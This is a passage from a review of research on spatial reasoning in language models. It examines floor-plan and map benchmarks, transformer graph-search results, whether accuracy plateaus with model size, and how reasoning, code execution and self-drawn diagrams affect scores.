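- They look fragmented because the important features for different tasks overlapped by only 12–18%. But the researchers seem to have trained a separate autoencoder for each task, and two autoencoders can divide the same information into different features.
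- They look poorly connected to answers because accuracy was low even where positions could be decoded. The most extreme case is Llama, which scored between 0% and 4% on every task. A score that far below chance probably means that its first token was usually not one of the four letters, which would be a problem with the answer format.

The study shows that a small model can build up a rough estimate of position as it reads and use it in its answer. It provides little evidence about larger models, or about models that write out their reasoning.

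### Links instead of coordinates

A model could also store spatial information without anything like a map. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) examines how eleven open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, store relations such as family ties and age order. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things, and the model had to answer a question about another relation that followed from them. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually do this, even when the names were random three-letter strings.

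The researchers then mixed activations from two prompts. One said that Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. The other described the same relationships between Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They replaced the activations for the first mention of Beth with those for Eve. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. If the activations had encoded that Eve is Daisy's daughter, the model should have named Daisy as her mother. The activations therefore seem to combine a name with a role in the family, and the model can attach a different name to the same role.

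Further experiments suggested that the models mostly store each stated relation as a separate link and join the links when a question requires it, rather than placing everyone in one shared coordinate system. The links are like a list of train connections, which is enough to plan a journey but not to work out the straight-line distance between two towns.

Qin and colleagues didn't test distances or floor plans, so it is unclear whether models handle rooms the same way. A model may not need a map to answer questions about a coordinate list, because it can look up each position in the prompt.

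### Changing the names but not the room

gpt-oss-120b's accuracy at repositioning fell from 60.5% to 40% when Rodionov and colleagues swapped the names of objects in the human-authored plans. The swap had much less effect on the other two tasks they tried.

| Model | View angle | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% → 73% | 70% → 77% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.5% → 35.5% | 45.5% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.5% → 43% | 70.5% → 74% |

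With 200 plans, differences of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance, so none of these changes is clear evidence of an effect. If gpt-oss-120b had been guessing from the names, its visibility score should have fallen sharply, because a list of objects on a line is correct only if it matches their actual positions. The swap is therefore evidence that the model uses geometry on at least two of the three tasks.

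The drop in repositioning performance suggests that something else interferes when a model has to move an object. Rodionov and colleagues report that a model told to move a relabelled "sofa" sometimes searched for furniture that resembled a sofa. A model can pick the wrong object even when it correctly represents where everything is.

Qin and colleagues used random names, which remove helpful clues but, unlike swapped names, don't add misleading ones. Their larger models still performed well. Testing gpt-oss-120b with labels such as "object 7" would show whether it depends on familiar names or was only misled by wrong ones.

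### Building a map from a description

Coordinates make it easy to look up a position, but prose descriptions force the reader to put the scene together. In May 2026, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested this with MentalMap, a benchmark based on 100 simulated homes described in eight languages. It has six levels:

- **Level 0:** facts about single objects
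- **Level 1:** relations to one reference object, such as what is in a given cupboard
- **Level 2:** relations that involve several objects
- **Level 3:** changes of viewpoint, such as converting "north" into "to your left" or working out what a turn does to the view
- **Level 4:** updates after objects are moved or changed
- **Level 5:** a structured list of the objects and what contains them

The table gives average scores over the eight languages for six of the thirteen models.

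| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 29.5% | 19.8% | 21.9% | 5.5% | 25.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.9% | 60.0% | 34.0% | 13.3% | 30.8% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.4% | 82.2% | 41.2% | 18.6% | 37.0% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.2% | 95.7% | 36.4% | 22.4% | 61.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.7% | 82.8% | 37.5% | 13.7% | 40.6% | 71.6% |
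| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.6% | 84.5% | 36.5% | 21.4% | 43.1% | 62.8% |
| People | – | – | – | 0% | 41.1% | – |

All six models did worst at level 3. Qwen2.5-32B scored 15 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B at recalling single facts but no higher at changing viewpoint. Pan and colleagues describe a universal "cliff" at level 3 and say it persists in models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They argue that it marks the boundary between remembering a scene and reasoning about it.

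Scores at level 3 are low, but the drop at that level is less distinct than this suggests. SmolLM2-1.7B already scored low at earlier levels, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. In most of the larger models, the biggest drop comes at level 2, when questions begin to involve several objects. Gemma-3-27B, for example, lost 59 points between levels 1 and 2 and another 14 at level 3. Pan and colleagues also say that, wherever a model scored above 40% at level 0, its level 3 score was less than half as high, but their tables contain two exceptions, Llama-3.1-8B in Korean and Gemma-2-9B in German.

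Some of the level 3 scores also look like artefacts of the answer format. On a true-or-false question about rotation, SmolLM2 scored 100% in Arabic and Thai and 0% in English and four other languages. This would happen if the model gave the same answer every time within a language and the correct answer was almost always the same. Leaving that question out lowered level 3 scores by an average of 3 points, so the question doesn't explain why those scores are low.

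At level 5, models write a list of which object is inside which container. A model can get this list right without representing where anything is in the room, so the recovery at this level isn't evidence of a map.

The most surprising result is that native speakers scored zero at level 3 in all eight languages. At least three speakers of each language tried a sample of the questions. People clearly can represent space, so failing these questions doesn't show that someone lacks the ability, and the same caution should apply to models. Pan and colleagues suggest that the questions are difficult because they require keeping a whole scene in verbal working memory.

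But the people tested couldn't take notes or draw a plan, skipped questions counted as wrong, and the researchers deliberately chose harder questions. The sample also included the true-or-false question, where guessing should have produced some correct answers, so a score of exactly zero suggests that people skipped most of the questions or that the scoring rejected their answers. The human result is a good reason not to treat failure at level 3 as a defect unique to models, but it isn't evidence that models are better than people at changing viewpoint.

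### How a transformer can search a graph

Even with a perfect map, a model must still compute the route. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which each layer uses attention to copy information between tokens. The number of layers is fixed, so a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next token. Researchers have used graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by links, to study what transformers can compute within this limit.

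Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers from scratch to find the next step on a path between two vertices of a graph. Their first models had six layers and trained on graphs of up to 41 vertices, with one-way links and no cycles. When the training examples ruled out shortcuts to the answer, the models learned to search almost perfectly.

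The researchers worked out how the model does this by tracing which attention operations affected the answer. For each vertex, the model stores a set of the vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. Suppose the links run 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5. Once the set for vertex 1 includes vertex 3, the next layer can add the set for vertex 3, which already includes vertex 5. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, from one step to two, four and eight.

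With network size fixed, the chance that a training run succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the network wider didn't reliably help on graphs of up to 31 vertices. Letting the model write out its search one step at a time made the task easier, but larger graphs were still difficult. With this step-by-step method, bigger models needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that the total didn't fall.

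Saparov and colleagues concluded that scaling up transformers with standard training would not produce robust search, but they said much larger models or other training methods might.

### The proof that transformers can learn to search

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi proved a more encouraging result, that a transformer with two layers can do depth-first search if it writes down each move. Depth-first search moves to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and otherwise goes back a step. One part of the second layer gives a high score to unvisited neighbours, and another gives a lower score to the previous vertex, so the model turns back only at a dead end. Ma and Sojoudi checked the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program.

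More layers allow the model to look ahead. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer can check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the goal within a total of

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. That is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and answer different questions.

| | Saparov and colleagues | Ma and Sojoudi |
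|---|---|---|
| Method | Training experiments | Proofs, with a small experiment |
| What training changes | The whole network | Only the part of the second layer that directs attention |
| Training data | Random graphs, generated without limit | One small graph with its vertices renamed in every possible way |
| Effect of size | Wider networks didn't reliably learn faster | Deeper networks can look exponentially further ahead |
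| Is the result learned? | Yes on small graphs, rarely on large ones | Yes for two-layer search, not shown for looking ahead |

The last row is the most important. Ma and Sojoudi proved that training produces a two-layer network that can search any graph with the same number of vertices, including unseen ones. They constructed the deeper networks by hand, so a transformer could achieve the exponential gain, but training may not find it. Their construction also lets tokens use information from later in the text, which ordinary text-generating models can't do. Looking ahead only detects whether the goal is within range, so it doesn't guarantee the shortest route.

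### What carries over to large models

Neither result establishes what a large model learns from ordinary text, but bad routes are unlikely to come from a basic limit on how far a transformer can search. A route around furniture usually has only a few bends, far fewer than the 129 steps that ten layers can cover in theory. Models that write out their reasoning also don't need to do the whole search before producing the first token, which may be why GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the mazes mentioned earlier with reasoning and few without it. That result is also evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Saparov and colleagues, though they didn't test the kind of extra training that reasoning models get.

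Rooms are also harder than these graphs in one respect, because the solver has to work out which points are linked. With the corner method, the points are the start, the goal and the corners of the furniture, and two points are linked only if the straight line between them keeps the required clearance. A typical synthetic room in *FloorplanQA* has about 1,000 pairs of points, and an average human-authored plan has nearly 12,000. A good solver can skip most of these pairs, but a single wrong link can put the route through a piece of furniture, even if the search is perfect.

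## Parameter count and the reported plateau

In *PlanQA*, the 2025 version of the floor-plan benchmark, Rodionov and colleagues reported that accuracy rose with parameter count up to about 30 billion and then levelled off. If that is true in general, reducing errors like these beyond that size would require something other than a bigger model.

This advice rests on three premises:

1. Accuracy on spatial questions stops rising once models reach a certain size.
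2. The levelling off is not an artefact of the models or tests that researchers chose.
3. It will continue in models larger than the ones tested so far.

If all three premises are true, increasing model size alone will not close the gap between language models and an exact solver. The third premise is a forecast, and testing it requires newer and larger models. Results from 2025 and 2026 are enough to test the first two, and they support both premises for some tasks, but not for floor plans given as coordinates.

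### What counts as a plateau

Let A(N) be the accuracy of a model with N parameters. Accuracy has a plateau between sizes N₁ and N₂ if it rose up to N₁, if

A(N₂) − A(N₁) ≈ 0

within the margin of error, and if A(N₂) is still well below the maximum. The models should also share their training methods and test conditions. Otherwise a loss from worse training can cancel a gain from size.

Model sizes differ by large factors, so it is convenient to measure the gain per doubling:

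g = (A(N₂) − A(N₁)) / log₂(N₂/N₁).

A model family that scores 50% with 8 billion parameters and 62% with 64 billion has gained 12 points over three doublings, or 4 points per doubling. If the trend continues, the next 4 points require another 64 billion parameters, and the 4 after that another 128 billion. On a chart with a linear scale for parameter count, the curve seems to level off, although the gain per doubling hasn't changed.

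Scores can also be flat without a plateau if a task is too easy or too hard for every model size tested. On distances in the synthetic rooms of *FloorplanQA*, gpt-oss-20b was right about 94% of the time and gpt-oss-120b about 99%, so a bigger model could gain almost nothing. Both Qwen3 models almost always failed to work out the free space in living rooms, with Qwen3-30B correct in 0.5% of rooms and Qwen3-235B in 3.5%.

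All-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress, because small error rates compound, as they do in long lists of constraints. For an answer that takes twenty independent steps, the share of correct answers changes like this:

| Accuracy per step | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

The first improvement, from 70% to 80%, barely changes the final score, while the last, from 95% to 99%, more than doubles it. A tolerance has a similar effect. Under FloorplanQA's 2% rule, a model's score rises very little when its typical error falls from 10% to 3%.

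Truncation can also flatten a curve. If a larger model writes longer answers under the same token limit, it may lose as many points by running out of tokens as it gains from better reasoning.

### How the choice of models can create a plateau

The eleven models in PlanQA differed in token limits as well as size, and only some had special training for reasoning. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its commercial models, so nobody outside the company can say where GPT-4.1 belongs on the parameter-count axis.

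With so few models, one strong mid-size model can flatten the curve. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored close to GPT-4.1 on the line-of-sight questions and far above most of the other models.

The January 2026 version of Rodionov and colleagues' *FloorplanQA* no longer makes the claim in its main text, and says only in an appendix that Qwen3-30B does about as well as larger models. This holds for some larger models but not others. The table lists the five standard models with published sizes. Kimi-K2 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the Coder version of Qwen3 has extra training for programming.

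| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 24 billion | 24 billion | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 480 billion | 35 billion | 50.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 47.8% |

Without Qwen3-235B, accuracy across these models would plateau at 30 billion parameters, rising from 30% to 52% and then staying at about 50% while size grew more than thirtyfold. But Qwen3-235B is the most accurate of the models, and it is about eight times the size at which the plateau would begin. Sorting the models by active parameters shows no clear pattern, since the model with the fewest scores higher than three of the other four.

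Qwen3-Coder-480B has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-235B and comes from the same developer, but it scored 15 points lower. Two differences unrelated to size may have contributed. Qwen3-Coder-480B was trained for programming, and it seems to have written much shorter answers, since it almost never reached its token limit, while Qwen3-235B did so on 14% of the questions.

### Pairs from the same family

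Comparing a small and a large model from the same release removes many, but not all, of these differences. FloorplanQA includes three such pairs. The overall scores in the table give the 200 human-authored plans as much weight as each group of 600 synthetic rooms. The finished-only figures exclude truncated answers.

| Pair | Overall | Overall, finished only | Valid routes in living rooms | Valid routes, finished only |
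|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B → Qwen3-235B | 51.6% → 65.9% | 55% → 76% | 20.3% → 44.8% | 37.9% → 72.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b → gpt-oss-120b | 60.2% → 75.5% | 72% → 77% | 37.7% → 66.0% | 63.1% → 66.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini → GPT-4.1 | 57.1% → 58.3% | 57% → 58% | 47.2% → 51.3% | 47.2% → 51.3% |

The Qwen3 pair most directly tests the claim that scores plateau at 30 billion parameters, because the smaller model is that size. The larger one scored 14 points higher, or about 5 points per doubling of parameter count. Chance would shift each overall score by only about one point, too little to explain the gain. The gpt-oss model with 117 billion parameters scored 15 points higher than the one with 21 billion, or about 6 points per doubling.

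GPT-4.1 and its mini version have similar average scores, which looks like a plateau, but without the models' sizes there is no way to tell where the plateau would be or how much bigger one model is than the other. Their scores on individual tasks also differ. GPT-4.1 did about 10 points better than mini on distances and free space, but 9 points worse on placement, 7 worse on repositioning and 6 worse on visibility. If both models had reached a shared limit, their scores on each task should be similar, so differences in training explain this pattern better.

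FloorplanQA also includes GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini scored higher, 70.6% to 65.5%, but it had twice the token allowance and ran with different settings, so this is not a fair test of size.

### Truncation in the family comparisons

The token limits also favoured the larger model in at least one of the three pairs. *FloorplanQA* allowed large models up to 12,288 tokens but mid-size models, including Qwen3-30B, only 8,192. The smaller model could therefore lose points because of its lower token limit.

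Token limits seem to matter a great deal for gpt-oss. On living-room routes, the 20b model ran out of tokens 40% of the time and the 120b model 1% of the time. The 120b model led by 28 points when all answers were counted, but by less than 4 points when only finished answers were counted. Its true advantage is probably between these figures, since finished answers tend to be for easier rooms.

For Qwen3, truncation had the opposite effect. Both models often ran out of tokens on living-room routes, the smaller one 46% of the time and the larger one 38%. The larger model led by 25 points across all answers and by 34 points among finished ones, so the smaller model's lower token limit is not the main reason for the gain in this family.

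### Total or active parameters

For Qwen3, the gain is roughly 5 points per doubling of either total or active parameters, because total parameters grew about eightfold between the two models and active parameters about sevenfold.

The choice between total and active parameters matters much more for gpt-oss. Total parameters grew by a factor of 5.6, but active parameters rose only from 3.6 to 5.1 billion, a factor of 1.4. The 15-point gain is therefore 6 points per doubling of total parameters, but about 30 points per doubling of active parameters. The second figure is implausibly large for an effect of active parameters alone, so either the inactive parameters matter or much of the gain comes from something else, such as truncation.

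### Qwen3 on grid puzzles

Spatial-Gym provides a longer series of model sizes within one family. Kaesberg and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same 500 grid puzzles. All four models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for each token, so their total and active parameter counts are equal.

When the models chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 2.6% to 10.6%. When they had to write out the whole path at once, accuracy rose to 12.6% at 14 billion parameters and then fell to 5.2% at 32 billion, below the 4-billion model's score. Kaesberg and colleagues think the drop probably comes from formatting errors, which the list of legal moves prevents. Someone who ran only the whole-path version might have concluded that planning ability peaks between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

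Scores on the step-by-step version do rise with parameter count, but slowly. The smallest Qwen3 model did barely better than random moves. The largest has 53 times as many parameters, or nearly six doublings, and the gain averages 1.4 points per doubling.

Differences between model families were just as large. The five models with 24 to 32 billion parameters scored between 2.6% and 11.4% step by step, a slightly wider range than the Qwen3 series covered over a fiftyfold increase in size.

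### A reported plateau on city maps

*Thinking on Maps* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest claim of a plateau outside PlanQA. The study turned small areas of 15 real cities into 20-by-20 grids, each with roads and 9 to 21 named places. A language-model agent explored each grid, seeing only the 5-by-5 window around it, until it had visited every place. The agent then answered 24 multiple-choice questions per city about directions, distances, nearest places, crowded areas and shortest routes.

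Wei and colleagues compared Qwen models of different sizes, keeping the exploration method, notes and prompt fixed. Accuracy rose quickly from small to medium models and then flattened, although the researchers don't specify the size at which this happened. Successive versions of Claude scored about the same as one another. The researchers conclude that basic spatial ability reaches a bottleneck that more parameters don't remove.

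This design is better than a comparison across families, and it supports the first premise for Qwen on this test. But the result is hard to extend to other models. In the main experiments, under the same settings, Qwen-3 scored 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86%. The questions were therefore not too hard for language models in general, and whatever limited Qwen limited Gemini less.

The fixed prompt may also have contributed to the plateau, because it asked for an answer without telling the models to reason step by step. Qwen-3's accuracy on directions rose from 41% to 79% with such an instruction. Accuracy might level off at a smaller model size when models answer directly than when they write out their reasoning.

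Changing the agent's notes affected scores more than most of the differences in model size in this section. When Wei and colleagues let the agents rely on the raw record of their exploration, GPT-5.2 scored 44%. An ordered list of the places it had visited, what it saw there and the routes between them took up about half as much space and raised the same model's score to 78%. A plateau across model sizes measured with only one kind of notes may therefore reflect the notes more than the models.

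### First-person video

*OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos, such as walks through buildings and streets. Most models received 128 frames from the part of the video before the question. The questions have four levels, from judging what is in view to building a map of everywhere the camera has been. The table gives results for two families of vision-language models from Alibaba.

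| Model | Total parameters (active) | All four levels | Mapping level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 46.8% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 235 billion (22 billion) | 53.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 billion | 45.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 45.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 51.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion (17 billion) | 52.1% | 45.4% |

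Qwen3.5 is the best example in these studies of a plateau near 30 billion parameters. Its overall score rose by 6 points as the models grew to 27 billion parameters, then by less than half a point as the total parameter count grew nearly fifteenfold. However, the largest model uses only 17 billion parameters per token, and no model in the series uses more than 27 billion.

Qwen3-VL doesn't fit that explanation. Its active parameters also fell in the last step, from 32 to 22 billion, yet its score rose by 5 points. It gained more per doubling of total parameters above 32 billion than below, the opposite of what the 30-billion claim predicts.

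Qwen3-VL gained only 4 points on the mapping level as its total size grew almost sixtyfold. People scored 79% on this level under a harder condition, because they watched the video before hearing the question and answered from memory, while the models received the question together with the frames. Mapping scores also barely changed in Google's Gemma 4 family, from 30% for the smallest version to 29% for the largest, although the overall score rose from 36% to 43%.

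The mapping level combines three kinds of question, and a breakdown for Qwen3-VL shows that size affected them differently.

| Question | 4 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which direction does one place lie from another? | 25.7% | 32.7% | 45.5% | 79.2% |
| Which places connect or adjoin? | 70.0% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 86.7% |
| Which overhead map matches the route? | 28.3% | 22.6% | 20.8% | 71.7% |

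The nearly flat average combines three different patterns. Accuracy on directions rose by 20 points across the three model sizes, with no sign of levelling off. Accuracy on connections stayed at about 70%, which is a true plateau because it is well above guessing and well below the human score. Accuracy on overhead maps was at a floor, with all three sizes close to the 25% expected from guessing. There were only 53 to 120 questions of each kind, so small changes mean little, but the gain on directions is too large to be chance.

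Missing frames don't explain the low scores. Li and colleagues gave five models frames taken only from the moments that contained the answer, and no model improved by more than 0.3 points.

### Dots with no scene around them

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, used pictures with nothing familiar in them. Each image has a set of blue dots and a set of red dots in the same pattern, with one set shifted, rotated or scaled. The model has to say, for example, whether the sets line up or which way the red dots should move.

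Qwen2.5-VL scored 51.1% with 7 billion parameters and 54.7% with 32 billion. Three leading commercial models scored between 77% and 83%, and untrained people between 84% and 94%. Gazak and colleagues take the small gain as a sign that scale alone is not enough in this range of sizes, but acknowledge that they have results from only one larger model. They also ran the larger model with each parameter compressed to 4 bits, which may have lowered its score.

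Compression can't have damaged the larger model very badly, because it got 91.5% of the shifts along a line right and about 82% of the shifts on a flat grid. It scored 48% on the direction of rotations, which is no better than guessing. The smaller model answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 rotation questions. The average of about 55% therefore combines high scores on some tasks with chance-level scores on others, and two model sizes are too few to establish a plateau.

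### A threshold at the same size

In PlanarBench, the graph-drawing test, Nikitin and Kravchenko also report a change at about 30 billion parameters, but they describe it as a "capability cliff" above which models begin to succeed. Almost every model below that size scored under 20 out of 199, and the smallest, with about 7 billion parameters, scored under 11.

The evidence for a cliff is about as weak as the evidence for a plateau at 30 billion parameters. One of the three low-scoring models cited for the cliff has 32 billion parameters and scored 17. Kimi-K2, with about a trillion, scored only 25 when it ran without extended thinking. Many of the high scorers are also recent reasoning models, so the effect of size is again hard to separate from those of training and age. Scores on this test would also jump even if ability rose smoothly, because a drawing gets little or no credit unless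 nearly every line is right.

The comparison within one model family is more useful. With the same thinking budget, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.5, Sonnet 4.5 scored 112.5 and Opus 4.5 scored 144. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but it sells them as small, medium and large. If size follows that order, the scores show no sign of levelling off as size increases among some of the strongest models of 2025.

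### Which tasks level off

The averages for each FloorplanQA task show where larger models helped. Each figure is the mean over kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and human-authored plans, and counts truncated answers as wrong.

| Task | Qwen3: 30B → 235B | gpt-oss: 20b → 120b | GPT-4.1: mini → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair distance | 77% → 91% | 81% → 94% | 76% → 86% |
| View angle | 65% → 84% | 79% → 92% | 82% → 83% |
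| Placement | 80% → 85% | 75% → 87% | 77% → 68% |
| Repositioning | 62% → 73% | 69% → 80% | 64% → 57% |
| Visibility | 78% → 91% | 79% → 88% | 79% → 73% |
| Free space | 23% → 31% | 58% → 75% | 28% → 39% |
| Largest rectangle | 11% → 32% | 10% → 33% | 10% → 13% |
| Valid route | 17% → 40% | 31% → 55% | 41% → 48% |

In gpt-oss and Qwen3, the two families with known sizes, scores on every task improved with size. The largest gains were on routes and the largest rectangle, the two tasks that require a search. When only finished answers are counted, most of the gpt-oss gain on routes disappears but its gain on rectangles remains, and both gains become larger for Qwen3. Planning therefore improved with size instead of reaching a plateau.

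Calculating free space is the one task where model size often made no practical difference. In living rooms, Kimi-K2 got 2.8% right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 0.2%, while gpt-oss-20b, about fifty times smaller than Kimi-K2, got 53%. Models often add up the areas of a rug and the sofa on top of it instead of counting the shared floor once. A model that uses the wrong method will get the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct, so its score stays near zero until the method changes.

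The better candidates for a plateau come mostly from tests with pictures or video. They include the connection questions in OVO-S-Bench and the test of partly hidden objects, where InternVL3 did no better with 78 billion parameters than with 38 billion. This may be because most of a vision-language model's parameters are usually in the part that handles language, and adding more of them may not help much if the difficulty is in extracting information from the image. Sophon provides some support for this explanation, because accuracy rose by 40 percentage points when Gazak and colleagues gave open models the dots as coordinates instead of pictures.

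Pictures can't fully explain the plateau, because Qwen2.5 also improved by almost nothing between 7 and 32 billion parameters on MentalMap's viewpoint questions, which are in prose. But people failed those questions too, so the lack of improvement may reflect a problem with the questions.

The first premise is therefore true of some tasks and some model families. The second premise does not hold for the original claim, because a pair of models starting at 30 billion parameters shows large gains on the same benchmark. The apparent plateau depends on which models one includes.

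The conclusion that size alone will not close the gap could still be right if progress is merely slow. At 5 points per doubling, Qwen3 would need about seven more doublings beyond 235 billion parameters, to roughly 30 trillion, to answer every FloorplanQA question correctly. This extrapolation is unreliable, since gains may shrink as scores approach 100% or speed up once models get most of the individual steps right. But even if the trend held, the model would be about thirty times the size of Kimi-K2 and would only match ordinary geometry software.

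## Longer reasoning, code, images and targeted training

On floor plans, Qwen3 gained only about 5 points each time its size doubled, so a large gain from size alone would require a much larger model. Developers and users can also let a model write more before it answers, let it run code, give it an image along with the coordinates, or train it on spatial problems. Each of these methods has raised accuracy on some tasks by more than doubling the model's size would, but has lowered it on others.

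### Longer reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can do far more computation before it answers. Rodionov and colleagues report that reasoning models scored 10 to 40 points higher than standard ones on the free space and largest rectangle tasks in synthetic rooms, but only modestly higher on routes. The table shows their results for each model, averaged over the three types of synthetic room. The last two columns show two versions of Qwen3-30B of the same size that differ mainly in their training for reasoning.

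| Task | Eight standard models | Seven reasoning models | Qwen3-30B, standard | Qwen3-30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View angle | 78% | 91% | 75% | 98% |
| Free space | 32% | 63% | 28% | 33% |
| Largest rectangle | 16% | 26% | 14% | 6% |
| Placement | 77% | 72% | 83% | 50% |
| Valid route | 42% | 33% | 20% | 15% |

On routes, the reasoning models scored 10 points lower on average than the non-reasoning models. Only the best reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, showed a modest gain over the best non-reasoning model, GPT-4.1, scoring 63% against 55%.

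Truncation explains much of this. Qwen3-30B Thinking ran out of tokens on 39% of all questions and the standard version on 7%. The thinking version got about 73% of its finished answers right, compared with 55% for the standard version and 76% for Qwen3-235B, which is eight times larger. Longer reasoning may therefore improve accuracy almost as much as an eightfold increase in size, although the questions the thinking version finished were probably easier than average.

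To measure the effect of the token limit, Vira and Harris gave two models the 75 inference questions from their benchmark under five limits and told the models what each limit was. GPT-5.2 scored 4% with 1,024 tokens, 76% with 32,768 and 73% with 65,536. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12% with 1,024 tokens and 55% with both 32,768 and 65,536. The final drop for GPT-5.2 is about two questions, so it is probably noise.

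Vira and Harris conclude that the models' capacity for spatial reasoning is saturated. That may be true of their questions, which they chose for being compact, but construction and planning tasks could benefit from more tokens. *FloorplanQA* set limits of 4,096 to 12,288 tokens, within the range where GPT-5.2 was still improving in Vira and Harris's tests. This is another reason to think those limits held the reasoning models back.

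Kaesberg and colleagues found that on Spatial-Gym's grid puzzles, extended reasoning was three to five times as accurate as standard inference, even when models chose one move at a time. The best step-by-step score was 16%, so a fivefold advantage is at most about 13 percentage points. More tokens didn't always help. Models wrote up to five times as much in the step-by-step version as in the one-shot version, and up to ten times as much when they could undo moves, but the strongest model solved fewer puzzles in both than in the one-shot version.

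### Why the tests disagree about reasoning

The clearest way to measure the effect of reasoning is to turn it on and off in the same model. Guo and colleagues did this with eight models in their text-only test of described scenes. With reasoning on, seven models improved by 3 to 8 points and one lost a point. Qwen3-8B scored 45.0% with reasoning, while Qwen2.5-72B, an older model nine times its size, scored 42.6% without extended reasoning.

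The gain for Qwen3-8B was very uneven:

| Type of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial puzzles | 56% | 84% |
| How the viewer or an object moved | 56% | 78% |
| The scene from another viewpoint | 32% | 50% |
| Mental rotation | 24% | 27% |
| Layout of a scene | 14% | 13.5% |
| Outcome of a robot's action | 39% | 28% |

Reasoning seems to help most when the answer follows from the description in several steps, each of which the model can do. It helps much less when the model starts from a wrong assumption. Snap uses this to explain why turning reasoning up left three models' scores unchanged and lowered those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 by 2 points. If a model has the wrong convention for left and right, a longer calculation will still give the wrong side. But both Gemini models in that comparison already scored 90%, so they had little room to improve, and 2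 points is only one or two questions.

Reasoning can also fail to help when the difficulty is in the pictures. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), models count objects that appear in several views of one scene, and explicit reasoning generally lowered their accuracy. The hard part is recognising the same object in different views, and a model that fails to do this will count the object twice even if it adds correctly. Reasoning can still help with pictures, since GPT-5.5 needed it to solve most of its image mazes.

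Writing down an intermediate step can even do harm if the step is wrong. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of up to eight objects and asked how two of them were related. In one version, the models first drew the objects on a grid of text characters. In another, the researchers supplied a correct drawing.

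| Model | Description only | After its own drawing | With a correct drawing | Relations its own drawing got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 66.6% | 83.7% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 82.3% | 90.1% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 83.8% | 92.8% | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.3% | 91.9% | 97.0% | 42.8% |

All four models were more accurate when given a correct drawing and less accurate, slightly or substantially, after making their own. Qwen3-30B made the least accurate drawings, and its accuracy fell the most. A model's drawing is still useful for checking its answer. When Qwen3-30B answered first and then drew, its answer agreed with its drawing 46% of the time, and 88.5% of those answers were correct, compared with 71% of all its answers.

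### Letting the model run code

A model with a code interpreter writes a program, runs it and reads the result. The computer does the arithmetic exactly, but the model still has to choose the method. Rodionov and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a Python interpreter on the 200 human-authored plans and on 200 of the synthetic rooms.

| Task | Human-authored: no code | With code | Synthetic: no code | With code |
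|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair distance | 56% | 99% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| View angle | 55% | 96% | 92% | 99% |
| Visibility | 46.5% | 86.5% | 80% | 89% |
| Placement | 64.5% | 95% | 65% | 92.5% |
| Repositioning | 47% | 83.5% | 56.5% | 48% |
| Free space | 16% | 44% | 41% | 28.5% |
| Largest rectangle | 7.5% | 3% | 12% | 11.5% |
| Valid route | 25% | 12.5% | 51% | 34% |

Code raised GPT-4.1's average accuracy over the eight tasks from 40% to 65% on the human-authored plans, but only from 62% to 63% on the synthetic rooms. Because code closed the gap, most of the extra difficulty of irregular plans was arithmetic, at least for this model.

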